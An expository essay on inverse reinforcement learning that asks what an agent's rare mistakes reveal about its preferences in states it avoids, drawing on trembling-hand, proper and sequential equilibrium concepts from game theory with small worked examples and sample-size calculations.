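# Trembles and Exploration as Evidence of What an Agent Values in Situations It Avoids

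## Why does an agent's usual behaviour not show what it wants elsewhere?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer watches a demonstrator act and looks for a reward function, a numerical description of what the demonstrator wants, that would make sense of those actions. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and a health economist who studies physicians' treatment decisions.

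An agent that acts well avoids most of the situations open to it, so a record of its behaviour contains no actions from those situations. A careful driver's log contains no skids, so it doesn't show what the driver would try to protect in one. Game theorists faced the same problem when they asked what a player would do at a point that good play never reaches. Many of them solved it by assuming that every player has some small probability of making an unintended move, which they call a tremble. Reward learning also has models of error, such as Boltzmann choice, in which an agent takes worse actions less often. To see how much such errors could add, it helps to start with what is missing when an agent never errs.

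### Decision processes

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. The reward r(s, a) is the payoff for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later payoffs, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t.

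A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects, and an optimal policy makes the expected return as large as possible. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Q counts everything that follows from an action, so an action with a poor immediate reward can still have a high value. An agent that makes no mistakes picks an action with the highest Q in every state it reaches.

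How often a policy visits each state also matters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard version of this quantity, the occupancy measure. For each state-action pair, it adds up the probability that the policy produces that pair at each time step, discounting later steps, and scales the total so that all pairs together sum to one. The expected return is then proportional to the sum, over all pairs, of occupancy times reward.

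A state is on path if the demonstrator reaches it when it acts as it intends, and off path otherwise. Off-path states have zero occupancy in this sum, so their rewards do not affect the demonstrator's return. Those rewards matter only because they affect the returns of policies the demonstrator did not choose.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, in *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, and already observed that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not fix the reward. Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They named the main trouble "degeneracy": the set is large. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards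 that depend on the state alone. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the rewards of the states, I is the identity matrix, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a holds the transition probabilities if the agent takes action a in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore requires that, from every state, the policy's action leads to next states with an average value at least as high as any other action would give.

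Setting R to zero satisfies all these inequalities for any policy, because every policy, including the demonstrator's, is then optimal. Any other constant reward has the same effect in a task that never ends, since every policy collects the same amount. In a task that can end early, the constant has to be zero, because a longer route would collect it more often. Kim and colleagues exclude zero by scaling all rewards to sum to one, but they still need further criteria to stop their method from returning a uniform reward.

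Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity about an agent's rewards. The first is the choice of units. In their setting, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so an observer can use either. The second, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would lead the agent to act differently elsewhere. Ignorance about off-path preferences falls under the second.

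More data of the same kind does not help. If two rewards lead to the same policy, they also lead to the same distribution of data, and no statistical method can then tell them apart. Kang therefore considers identification (what unlimited data would settle, under stated assumptions about the demonstrator) before estimation (what a finite sample settles).

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a result on how many runs an observer needs to learn what a demonstrator does in every state it visits. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, it visits n states, and a single run passes through the rarest of them with probability p. If the runs are long enough, then after about log(n/δ)/p runs the observer has seen every visited state, and what the demonstrator does there, with probability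 1 − δ. With 20 visited states, p = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 600 runs. If the rarest state turns up once in a thousand runs, it is about 6,000. These are estimation problems that more runs can solve, but no number of runs is enough for a state the demonstrator never visits, because p is zero for that state.

### Stay or Leave

A case with two decisions is enough to show what goes missing.

- At the first state the agent may Stay, which pays 2 and ends the episode, or Leave, which pays 0 and takes it to state D.
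- At D the agent may go Left, which pays 1, or Right, which pays 0. Either move ends the episode.

The episode lasts at most two steps, so we can ignore discounting (γ = 1). Staying earns a reward of 2, while Leaving and then going Left earns 0 + 1 = 1, so an agent that makes no mistakes always Stays.

Suppose the observer knows the layout and both payoffs at the first state, and lacks only the payoffs at D, which are x for Left and y for Right. An agent that leaves the first state can take whichever of the two it prefers, so staying is optimal only if 2 ≥ x and 2 ≥ y. By watching the agent stay, the observer learns only that neither payoff at D exceeds 2, however many episodes it watches.

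Even that much assumes that the observer knows the first-state payoffs and where each action leads. Without the payoffs, the observer would learn only that the payoff from Staying is at least the payoff from Leaving plus the larger of x and y. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, point out that even infinitely many samples carry no information about where an action leads if nobody in the data ever takes it. Someone who had only recordings of Staying could not know that D exists.

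There are three things an observer might want to know about D, and they differ in how much they demand.

| Target | Meaning at D | True answer | What Staying rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Which action the agent prefers | Left | Nothing |
| Gap | How much more one action is worth than the other: Q(D, Left) − Q(D, Right) | 1 | Nothing |
| Reward | The payoffs themselves, (x, y) | (1, 0) | Any payoff above 2 |

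The reward determines the gap and the gap determines the ranking, but the ranking doesn't determine the gap, nor the gap the reward. At D the gap is x − y, because the episode ends with the move. In longer problems the gap is a difference in Q, so it also depends on what follows each action.

### The feasible reward set

Much of the recent theory describes the whole feasible reward set instead of picking one reward. This set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour and the assumed model of the demonstrator. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls it the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimising.

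Definitions of which rewards fit a faultless demonstrator differ in how they treat states it never visits. A 2021 definition accepted a reward only if it made the demonstrator's policy optimal in every state, visited or not, so applying it requires knowing what the demonstrator would do in states it never reaches. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli require only that the policy achieve the highest possible return from the start. They prove that it does so exactly when the demonstrator's action in each visited state is at least as good as any alternative, whatever we assume it would do in unvisited states.

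In the example, the agent could go Left or Right at D. Staying is best when x ≤ 2 if it would go Left, and when y ≤ 2 if it would go Right. Both conditions have to hold, so the feasible set is a quadrant of the plane, with a corner at (2, 2) and no limit below or to the left. The true payoffs (1, 0) lie in it, and so do (0, 1), (2, −50) and (−1000, −1000).

The line x = y divides this quadrant into two mirror-image halves. Left is better in the half where x > y and Right is better in the other, so the ranking is undetermined. The size of the gap is undetermined too, because the quadrant contains every possible gap. For example, x = 2 and y = −498 give a gap of 500 in favour of Left. If the observer saw the faultless agent choose Left once at D, only the half with x ≥ y would remain possible. That would settle the ranking, except for ties, but the gap could still be any value from zero upwards.

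*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out, for the general case, exactly which changes to a reward leave an optimal agent's paths unaltered. It finds that the reward in unvisited states is effectively unconstrained, except that it must not make leaving the visited region worthwhile. This exception is why the payoffs at D have a ceiling of 2.

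One response is to average over the feasible set. Because the set is unbounded, Lazzati and Metelli first restrict it to a bounded part. They bound the values and advantages that the rewards produce, so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards. The more obvious restriction, to rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others before anyone has seen a demonstration.

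Up to a change of units, the average reward at each visited state is then 1 for the action the demonstrator took and 0 for every other action. At unvisited states it is 1/A for every action, where A is the number of actions. For example, if the agent would go Left at D, the average reward there is 1 for Left and 0 for Right. If it would go Right, these values are swapped. The two cases have equal weight, so the overall average is 1/2 for each action.

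Those equal numbers follow from the decision to treat all policies alike, so they are not evidence that the agent is indifferent at D. An observer who started with a different weighting could infer a preference for Left or for Right from the same recordings, and that preference would come entirely from the weighting.

The missing behaviour may also not exist at all. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) notes that an expert's policy might reasonably not be well defined at states the expert never visits. An agent that always Stays may never have formed a plan for D, but it could still care about what happens there. This is one reason to define the targets by values and rewards rather than by a hypothetical action.

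### Potential shaping

Some ambiguity would remain even if the observer could watch the agent at every state. Ng, Harada and Russell described its main source in 1999. Potential shaping changes the reward by moving value between neighbouring states while leaving behaviour as it was. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with Φ = 0 at the end of an episode. In the notation of Skalse and colleagues, the new reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is

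R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Kang writes the potential with the opposite sign, which does not change the result. In the example, D has a potential of 3 and the first state has a potential of 0.

| Choice | Original payoff | Change | Shaped payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 − 0 | 2 |
| Leave | 0 | + 3 − 0 | 3 |
| Left at D | 1 | + 0 − 3 | −2 |
| Right at D | 0 | + 0 − 3 | −3 |

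Leaving and then going Left used to give a total reward of 0 + 1 = 1, and it now gives 3 − 2 = 1. Leaving and then going Right still gives 0. The agent still Stays, and if someone put it at D it would still go Left, by the same margin of 1. Shaping preserves the ranking and the gap, but it changes the reward for Left from 1 to −2 without changing behaviour anywhere. To choose between the two tables, an observer needs a fact from outside the behaviour, which in this example is that the reward for Leave is 0.

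Shaping differs from a less restricted kind of change that leaves behaviour unchanged only because the agent avoids D. If we subtract 3 from both payoffs at D and keep the payoff of Leave at 0, the agent still Stays, and it would still go Left at D. But going to D and then Left now gives a total of −2 instead of 1, so the agent regards the detour as much worse. This is a real difference in preference, but a faultless agent's behaviour does not reveal it as long as the payoff of Stay is 2. If that payoff were −1, the agent with the original payoffs would Leave and the agent with the lowered ones would Stay.

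### Uses for off-path preferences

An observer who only wants to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment doesn't need to know what the demonstrator wants elsewhere. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli defend their definition by noting that a policy that matches the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visits never reaches the other states, so what it would do there doesn't affect its return. Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given purpose if every reward consistent with the data gives the same answer for that purpose.

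An agent's usual behaviour is often not enough to predict what it will do after the environment changes. If the option to Stay is removed, the agent goes to D in every episode, and predicting its move there requires knowing how it ranks the options at D, which can't be inferred from any of the earlier recordings. Now suppose Staying remains possible but its payoff drops to 0.5. The agent would Leave if the payoffs at D were (1, 0), but would still Stay if they were (0.4, −0.6), even though the ranking of the options at D and the gap between them are the same in both cases. Predicting this choice requires knowing the reward, or at least the value of the best option at D.

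Skalse and colleagues conclude that nothing can be guaranteed when the old and new environments have very different reachable states, because the learned reward will then depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases. A simulation by Lazzati and Metelli gives an example of such a bias. Their demonstrator moves right for a few cells on a ten-by-ten grid and stops. They then reverse the movement actions, so that the action for right moves the agent left, and plan in the new grid with the averaged reward. The resulting policy largely repeats the demonstrated actions. That choice is defensible if the observer has no other evidence, but if the demonstrator wanted to reach a place on the right, the same actions now move the agent away from it.

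The other use is helping the agent after a fault or a shove lands it at D. The helper has to decide where to send it, and the ranking is enough for that decision. The helper can also use the gap to judge how much value to give up for the better option. In the example, sending the agent Left instead of Right is worth a loss of up to 1. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a related arrangement, in which a machine acts for a person across a sequence of tasks and tries to limit the number of tasks in which it surprises the person by acting worse than they would have. After each surprise the person demonstrates what they wanted, so the machine learns the missing preference only after making a mistake.

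A helper who has only seen the agent Stay can use the rule proposed in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), which is to choose whatever has the smallest loss under the worst reward in the feasible set. The rule needs a lower limit on the payoffs, because otherwise the worst loss at D has no bound. If the helper knows that both payoffs lie between 0 and 10, the robust choice before any observation is to toss a coin between Left and Right, with a worst-case expected loss of 5. Once the helper has seen the agent Stay, neither payoff can exceed 2, so the robust choice is still to toss a coin, but the worst-case expected loss falls to 1.

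## What do trembling-hand refinements assume about mistakes?

If the agent sometimes left the first state by accident, a helper could watch what it did at D. Game theorists developed precise models of such accidents in the 1970s, but used them to judge which plans are reasonable.

### Plans for points that play never reaches

A strategy in a game specifies an action, or a probability for each action, at every point where the player might have to move. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

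This condition doesn't limit what a player plans to do at a point that play never reaches. Changing that plan wouldn't affect the player's payoff, so the player can't gain by changing it, however bad the planned action would be. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the example of a firm that considers entering a monopolist's market. If the firm stays out, it earns 0 and the monopolist earns 300. If it enters and the monopolist shares the market, the firm earns 40 and the monopolist earns 50. If it enters and the monopolist starts a price war, the firm loses 10 and the monopolist earns 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm stays out because the monopolist plans a price war. The plan doesn't reduce the monopolist's earnings as long as the firm stays out, but if the firm entered, the monopolist would earn 0 instead of 50 by carrying it out.

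In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning any later part of the game that could stand as its own game. Once the firm has entered, sharing the market is the monopolist's best reply, so the equilibrium with the price war fails this requirement. Equilibria that meet it are called subgame perfect. Of the two definitions of a faultless demonstrator, the one from Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli corresponds to Nash equilibrium, and the stricter 2021 definition corresponds to subgame perfection.

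### The Tremble Game

Some subgame perfect equilibria survive only if nobody ever makes a mistake. In Rasmusen's Tremble Game, Smith moves first and chooses Out, which ends the game, or In, which lets Jones choose Up or Down. The payoffs below follow the pattern required for the game.

| Smith | Jones | Smith's payoff | Jones's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | does not move | 1 | 1 |
| In | Up | 1 | 2 |
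| In | Down | 0 | 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises: (Out, Down), (Out, Up) and (In, Up). Subgame perfection removes (Out, Down), because Jones would prefer Up if Smith played In. It leaves (In, Up), because Smith gets 1 either way and has no reason to switch to Out.

Now suppose that Jones intends to play Up but plays Down with a small probability e. Smith then gets 1 − e on average from playing In and still gets 1 from playing Out. Smith therefore prefers Out, however small e is, and (In, Up) is no longer an equilibrium.

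If Smith also trembles, intending Out but playing In with probability d, Jones's plan begins to matter. Planning Up is worth (1 − d) × 1 + d × 2 = 1 + d to Jones, and planning Down is worth 1 − d, so Jones plans Up. Only (Out, Up) is left, even though Jones would be better off at (In, Up) and Smith would be no worse off.

### Selten's perturbed game

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, turned this reasoning into a general definition. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out the construction in full. At each decision h, the player has a small probability ε_h of suffering what Selten called "momentary insanity". An unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the action, and it picks each available action c with some positive probability σ_h(c). If the player intended to choose c with probability s_h(c), the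 actual probability is

(1 − ε_h) × s_h(c) + ε_h × σ_h(c)

Every action therefore has a minimum probability of ε_h × σ_h(c), whatever the player intends. If there are two actions, ε_h = 0.02, and σ_h gives each action probability 1/2, the player takes the intended action 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. The chance of a lapse does not depend on which action the player intended. Lapses are independent across decisions and across players.

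The result is a perturbed game, in which play reaches every decision with positive probability. In an equilibrium of this game, each player's intention at each decision is the best one available, given the errors everyone may make. A set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games along some sequence in which the error probabilities shrink to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium if players never forget what they knew or did.

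The strategies need to survive only one sequence of mistakes, so a theorist may pick whichever sequence supports them. Harsanyi and Selten later studied a stricter version in which all mistakes are equally likely.

### Myerson's ordering of mistakes

This freedom allows some odd equilibria. The game below is one of van Damme's, with an unspecified payoff set to 2. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

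| Player 1 | Player 2 plays Red | Player 2 plays Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| High | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Low | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

If player 2 plays Blue, player 1 does best by playing Out. If player 1 plays Out, player 2 gets 2 from either colour, so only player 1's mistakes can break the tie. If player 1 mistakenly plays High 1% of the time and Low 2% of the time, Red is worth 1.97 to player 2 and Blue is worth 1.98, which makes (Out, Blue) a perfect equilibrium.

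But Low is the worse mistake, because it gives player 1 nothing whichever colour player 2 picks, while High always gives at least 1. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, therefore assumed that worse mistakes are less likely because, as van Damme explains it, a player will try harder to prevent them.

In Myerson's definition, a set of strategies is ε-proper if every strategy has positive probability and the following holds for each player:

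if a pays less than b against the other players' strategies, then P(a) ≤ ε × P(b)

A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper strategies as ε goes to zero. With ε = 0.01, player 1 may play Low at most a hundredth as often as High. Red is then better for player 2, and once player 2 plays Red, player 1 prefers High, which gives a payoff of 3, so (Out, Blue) is perfect but not proper. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, and Myerson showed that every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium. He had reached the idea independently of Selten in a 1974 student paper, published in 1996 as *An early paper on the refinement of Nash equilibrium*.

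Myerson's condition uses only the order of the payoffs. A strategy whose payoff is 0.001 lower than another's has the same upper limit on its probability as one whose payoff is 1,000 lower. If a demonstrator erred in this way, frequent visits to D could show which action it ranks higher, but not how much higher. Estimating the difference would require a model in which the probability of an error falls as the loss grows, as in quantal response equilibrium.

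### Beliefs at unreached points

A player who has to move unexpectedly may not know which mistake led to their turn. Suppose player 2 in the game above moves only if player 1 does not choose Out, and cannot see whether player 1 chose High or Low. Player 2 does better with Red if High is more likely and with Blue if Low is. Bayes' rule cannot give the probabilities of High and Low when player 1 was certain to choose Out, because it would divide zero by zero.

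Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made such beliefs part of the definition of equilibrium. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey 1987) explains that beliefs on the equilibrium path follow from the strategies and Bayes' rule, while beliefs elsewhere are limits of the beliefs along a sequence of strategies that approaches the equilibrium strategies. Every strategy in the sequence gives every action positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies at each step. If the probabilities of High and Low are ε and 2ε, player 2 assigns a probability of 2/3 to Low at every step and in the limit. If they are ε and ε², the probability player 2 assigns to Low goes to zero. Kreps and Wilson call beliefs consistent if some such sequence produces them. A sequential equilibrium combines consistent beliefs with strategies that are optimal at every decision,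 given those beliefs.

So the belief depends entirely on the relative rates of the two trembles, which the definition does not restrict. Kreps and Wilson had offered a more intuitive account, in which a surprised player forms a new hypothesis about which strategies are being played and derives beliefs from it. Kreps and Ramey showed that consistent beliefs cannot always be derived this way. Van Damme thinks the intuition is wrong, because a rational player could have foreseen the surprise and would have no reason to reassess the game.

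Kreps and Wilson use trembles only to form beliefs. Strategies must be optimal in the limit, where nobody errs, but need not be optimal while players still tremble. This is why (In, Up) in the Tremble Game is a sequential equilibrium but not a perfect one, since Smith is indifferent between In and Out unless Jones might slip. Such ties are rare, and for almost all payoffs the perfect and sequential equilibria of a game coincide.

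### A slip at one decision or a wrong plan

Selten's players tremble separately at each decision. A theorist can instead let each player tremble once, when choosing a complete strategy for the whole game. Dilmé (2025) explains in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* that with separate trembles, a player who deviates is a rational player who has made a mistake, whereas with a single tremble, a deviation is a sign that the player is irrational and is following some fixed plan regardless of payoffs.

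Dilmé illustrates this with a short game in which both players always receive the same payoff. Player 1 can stop, which gives each player 2, or pass. Player 2 can then stop, which gives each player 1, or pass. If both pass, player 1 chooses between stopping, for 0 each, and passing, for 3 each. If player 1's first pass was only a slip, player 2 should expect player 1 to choose sensibly at the end, and so should pass too. Player 1 foresees this and passes on purpose, so each player gets 3.

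Now suppose that player 1 has a small chance of following a wrong plan from the outset, and that the most likely wrong plan is to pass first and stop at the end. If that plan is nine times as likely as the plan of passing twice, player 2's pass is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average. Player 2 would rather stop and get 1, so player 1 does better to stop at once and get 2. Dilmé shows that this outcome persists as the chance of irrationality goes to zero.

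The same distinction determines what an observer can learn at D. Suppose the agent intends to Stay and, if it ever finds itself at D, to go Left. Give it a 2% chance of a lapse in which it picks at random with equal probabilities, and watch 100,000 episodes. The expected counts are:

| What the lapse affects | Leaves | Then Left | Then Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision at a time | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
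| The whole plan | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The agent reaches D equally often whether its mistakes affect one decision at a time or the whole plan. In the first case, it has usually recovered by the time it gets to D, so its move there shows its preference, but in the second, its move at D is part of the same mistake. If some wrong plans are more likely than others, an agent that prefers Left could even choose Right more often at D.

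Myerson's ordering fixes this because it applies to whole plans. Leaving and going Right has a lower payoff than Leaving and going Left, so with ε = 0.05 the agent must choose the plan with Left at least twenty times as often as the plan with Right. Van Damme proved more generally in 1984 that a proper equilibrium, which is defined on whole strategies, leads to sensible behaviour at each decision however the game unfolds.

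The effect of assuming separate trembles at each decision also depends on what counts as one decision. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, point out that splitting a choice among three actions into two choices between two can change the set of sequential equilibria. In the game with Red and Blue, suppose player 1 first chooses between Out and In, and then, after In, between High and Low. Low is then a second, separate mistake, so player 2 should expect High. If player 1 picks among all three at once, a slip to Low can be as likely as a slip to High. An observer who models a demonstrator also has to divide its behaviour into decisions, and the division affects what the observer can infer from an error.

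### A player's own future mistakes

In Selten's version, players guard against their own later errors as well as other players'. Van Damme gives an example in which player 1 can either make a simple choice or hand it to player 2. The right choice gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and the wrong one gives 0, whoever makes it, and both players prefer the right one. If player 1 expects to slip 2% of the time and expects player 2 to slip 1% of the time, handing over is worth 0.99 and keeping the choice is worth 0.98. Handing over is therefore part of a perfect equilibrium. Yet it is weakly dominated, because keeping the choice and getting it right gives player 1 at least as high a payoff whatever player 2 does, and sometimes a higher one.

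Jean-François Mertens supported this criticism with a voting game, which Hillas and Kohlberg describe. Two players agree on what the right decision is and vote on who should make it. If they pick the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically, and if each votes for himself, they toss a coin to choose who decides. The only equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies has both players voting for themselves and then deciding correctly. Selten's definition excludes this equilibrium because at least one player must be as likely as the other to make a mistake, or more likely, and that player does better by voting for the other.

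Van Damme's alternative is quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which each player allows for others' mistakes but assumes their own future choices will go as planned. Under this concept, player 1 keeps the choice in the first game. Mertens judged it "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, object with a one-player example. The player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or move on to a second decision between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfect equilibrium permits moving on, although a player who might slip would do better to take the payoff immediately. In Blume and Meier's version, players consider their own future errors but treat them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's errors combined.

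This dispute matters even for an observer watching a single agent, because what Staying reveals depends on whether the agent plans around its own errors. Suppose the payoffs at D are 2.5 for Left and −50 for Right, and that the agent would slip to the wrong action there 1% of the time. An agent that ignores its slips Leaves, since 2.5 is more than 2. An agent that allows for them values the visit to D at 0.99 × 2.5 − 0.01 × 50 = 1.975, and Stays. The ceiling of 2 therefore holds for each payoff at D only if the agent assumes it won't slip. Otherwise the ceiling applies to an average of the two payoffs, weighted by the probability of a slip.

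### What an observer would be borrowing

An observer who brings trembles into reward learning takes over several assumptions about the demonstrator.

- Every action has a positive probability at every decision. A demonstrator that makes many small errors but never this one leaves D as unknown as before.
- Errors at different decisions are independent. An agent that slips into D is then no more likely than usual to slip again once it is there. A driver who skids because of drink breaks this assumption, since the drink also affects how the driver handles the skid.
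- The probability of a lapse does not depend on the intended action. Someone who tends to press the key next to the right one breaks this assumption, because which wrong key they hit depends on which key they meant.
- Errors vanish in the limit. The intended action is therefore always by far the most frequent one, and states that need several errors become extremely rare. If each error has a 1% chance, a state three errors away appears once in a million episodes.
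- Errors are either unrelated to the stakes or ordered by them. Selten's definition contains no link between the cost of a mistake and its probability, while Myerson's makes worse mistakes rarer by at least a factor of ε.

Game theorists have disputed the independence assumption most. Van Damme calls the idea behind it persistent rationality, meaning that players try to do their best every time they move, however many mistakes they have made. He reports several objections. Ken Binmore argued that human rationality may depart from the ideal in systematic ways, and urged theorists to model the thinking that produces the errors. Philip Reny argued that once a player has made a plainly irrational move, the others can no longer assume that player is rational. Robert Aumann, however, defended the standard reasoning for games in which every player sees all earlier moves.

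### Reasoning from behaviour to payoffs

Game theorists work out behaviour from payoffs, but an observer has to infer payoffs from behaviour, and an argument that is sound in game theory may not work for that inference. Suppose Jones's payoffs after In are swapped in the Tremble Game, so that Up gives Jones 0 and Down gives 2. Jones now plans Down, and Smith, who would get 0 from In, still chooses Out. Given the payoffs, trembles select (Out, Up) in the original game and (Out, Down) in the new one. An observer who sees only Smith choosing Out cannot tell the two games apart, and learns Jones's preference only if Smith slips.

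Known payoffs also let the theorist say which actions are mistakes. Hillas and Kohlberg, citing work by Reny and by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine, report that if an unexpected action may mean that the player who took it has different payoffs from those in the model, every equilibrium that survives some pattern of whole-strategy trembles remains reasonable. If it may also mean that other players' payoffs are different, they report, every Nash equilibrium remains reasonable. Much of what trembles achieve in game theory therefore depends on holding the payoffs fixed, which an observer trying to learn them cannot do. An unexpected action may also be part of a deliberate plan, which is how theories of forward induction interpret it.

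The observer also cannot choose a convenient pattern of errors. Selten's definition requires only that some pattern support the equilibrium, but to infer a preference from 990 moves Left and 10 moves Right, the observer needs to know something about the errors that actually produced those moves.

### Hypothetical mistakes and real ones

Selten introduced trembles to refine the concept of equilibrium, not to describe how often people err. According to its abstract, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* continues an effort to exclude equilibria that prescribe unreasonable behaviour in parts of the game that play never reaches. Subgame perfection, an earlier idea, had not excluded all of them. Van Damme explains that Selten treated complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality. Mistakes make every decision reachable, so every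 plan has consequences, and in the limit, the mistakes disappear. In a 1978 paper on a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, Selten concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance to human behaviour, and he proposed a separate theory of limited rationality.

Refinements can do without mistakes altogether. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, give each player an ordered list of theories about what the others will do. The player compares actions under the first theory and uses each later theory only to break ties left by the earlier ones. Every action of the other players must appear in at least one theory, but an action that first appears in the second theory is infinitely less likely than one in the first.

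In the Tremble Game, Smith's first theory is that Jones plays Up, which leaves In and Out tied. Smith's second theory, that Jones plays Down, breaks the tie in favour of Out. Smith never assigns an ordinary positive probability to Jones making a mistake, and neither player ever makes one. Blume and colleagues prove that perfect equilibria can be described this way, and that proper equilibria can too if each player regards another player's worse actions as infinitely less likely than the better ones. A demonstrator that reasoned like this would plan as carefully as one that trembles, but it would make no errors for an observer to study.

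Theorists still disagree about whether rational play needs the possibility of real mistakes. Hillas and Kohlberg quote Aumann's view that "True rationality requires 'noise'; it cannot grow on sterile ground". They disagree, and hold that one can sensibly analyse a game in which nobody ever errs. They add that if players do make errors, the theorist can include the error probabilities explicitly in the game.

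An observer has to include error rates in the model, because they determine how often the agent visits D. An agent that Leaves by mistake 1% of the time visits D about 1,000 times in 100,000 episodes, while one that does so once in ten million episodes will almost certainly not visit D in that time. Selten's limit treats these two agents alike.

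## What can be learned from mistakes that have nothing to do with the stakes?

A tremble of the kind Selten described has the same probability whatever the agent wants, so an observer learns nothing about the agent's preferences from the tremble itself. Suppose the agent in the Stay or Leave example takes the unintended action 1% of the time, independently at each decision. It then leaves the first state in 1% of runs, whether it prefers Left or Right at D. The observer does learn from the departure that D exists and that Leaving leads there, but those are facts about the environment.

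The move after a tremble is informative because the agent usually intends it. At D, an agent that prefers Left goes Left 99% of the time, while one that prefers Right does so 1% of the time. If the observer starts out thinking both preferences equally likely, one move Left makes the odds 99 to 1 that the agent prefers Left, and a second makes them 9,801 to 1. The tremble helps only by bringing the agent to a state where its intended action is informative. The same is true when a learning agent explores by picking actions at random.

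### What a hundred visits settle

In 10,000 runs, the agent reaches D about 100 times and goes Left on about 99 of those visits. The observer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one visit within the first 299 runs. The observer can learn the ranking without knowing the exact error rate, as long as it knows that the agent makes the intended move more than half the time.

Further visits don't reveal the gap or the reward. The table shows the expected counts for five different pairs of payoffs at D.

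| Payoffs for Left and Right | Gap | Visits to D | Then Left | Then Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 1 and 0.999 | 0.001 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 1 and −999 | 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| −50 and −51 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1, in favour of Right | 100 | 1 | 99 |

The first four rows are identical, so an observer could not tell them apart even with unlimited data. The only gap an observer can identify under this model is zero. If the agent went Left 60 times and Right 40 times, neither preference would fit, and the observer would have to conclude that the agent was indifferent. But an indifferent agent might also go Left every time, so a lopsided count does not rule out indifference.

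A ranking can narrow down the reward if the observer knows what one of the options pays. Suppose D had a third option with a known payoff of 0.8. If the agent still went Left, Left would have to pay at least 0.8, and we already know from the agent's habit of Staying that Left pays no more than about 2. The payoff of Right would still have no lower limit.

If an agent can tremble at every decision, with some chance of taking any action, an observer with unlimited data can learn its intended action in every state it can reach. The observer can then apply the stricter 2021 definition of the feasible reward set, which requires the policy to be optimal in every state. Even then, the observer cannot rule out potential shaping, because it does not change the intended action in any state.

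### States several mistakes away

An agent reaches some states only if it leaves its usual path by making two or more mistakes. If it has one opportunity for each mistake and an error rate of 1%, visits become rare very quickly as the number of required mistakes grows.

| Mistakes needed | Share of runs that reach the state | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
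| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

At one minute per run, three million runs would take more than five years. Even more runs are needed if the agent has many actions. If the 1% is spread evenly over ten wrong actions, each has a probability of 0.1%, and a state that requires three particular mistakes occurs once in a billion runs. Longer runs give the agent more opportunities to make mistakes, but also more time to correct one before making the next.

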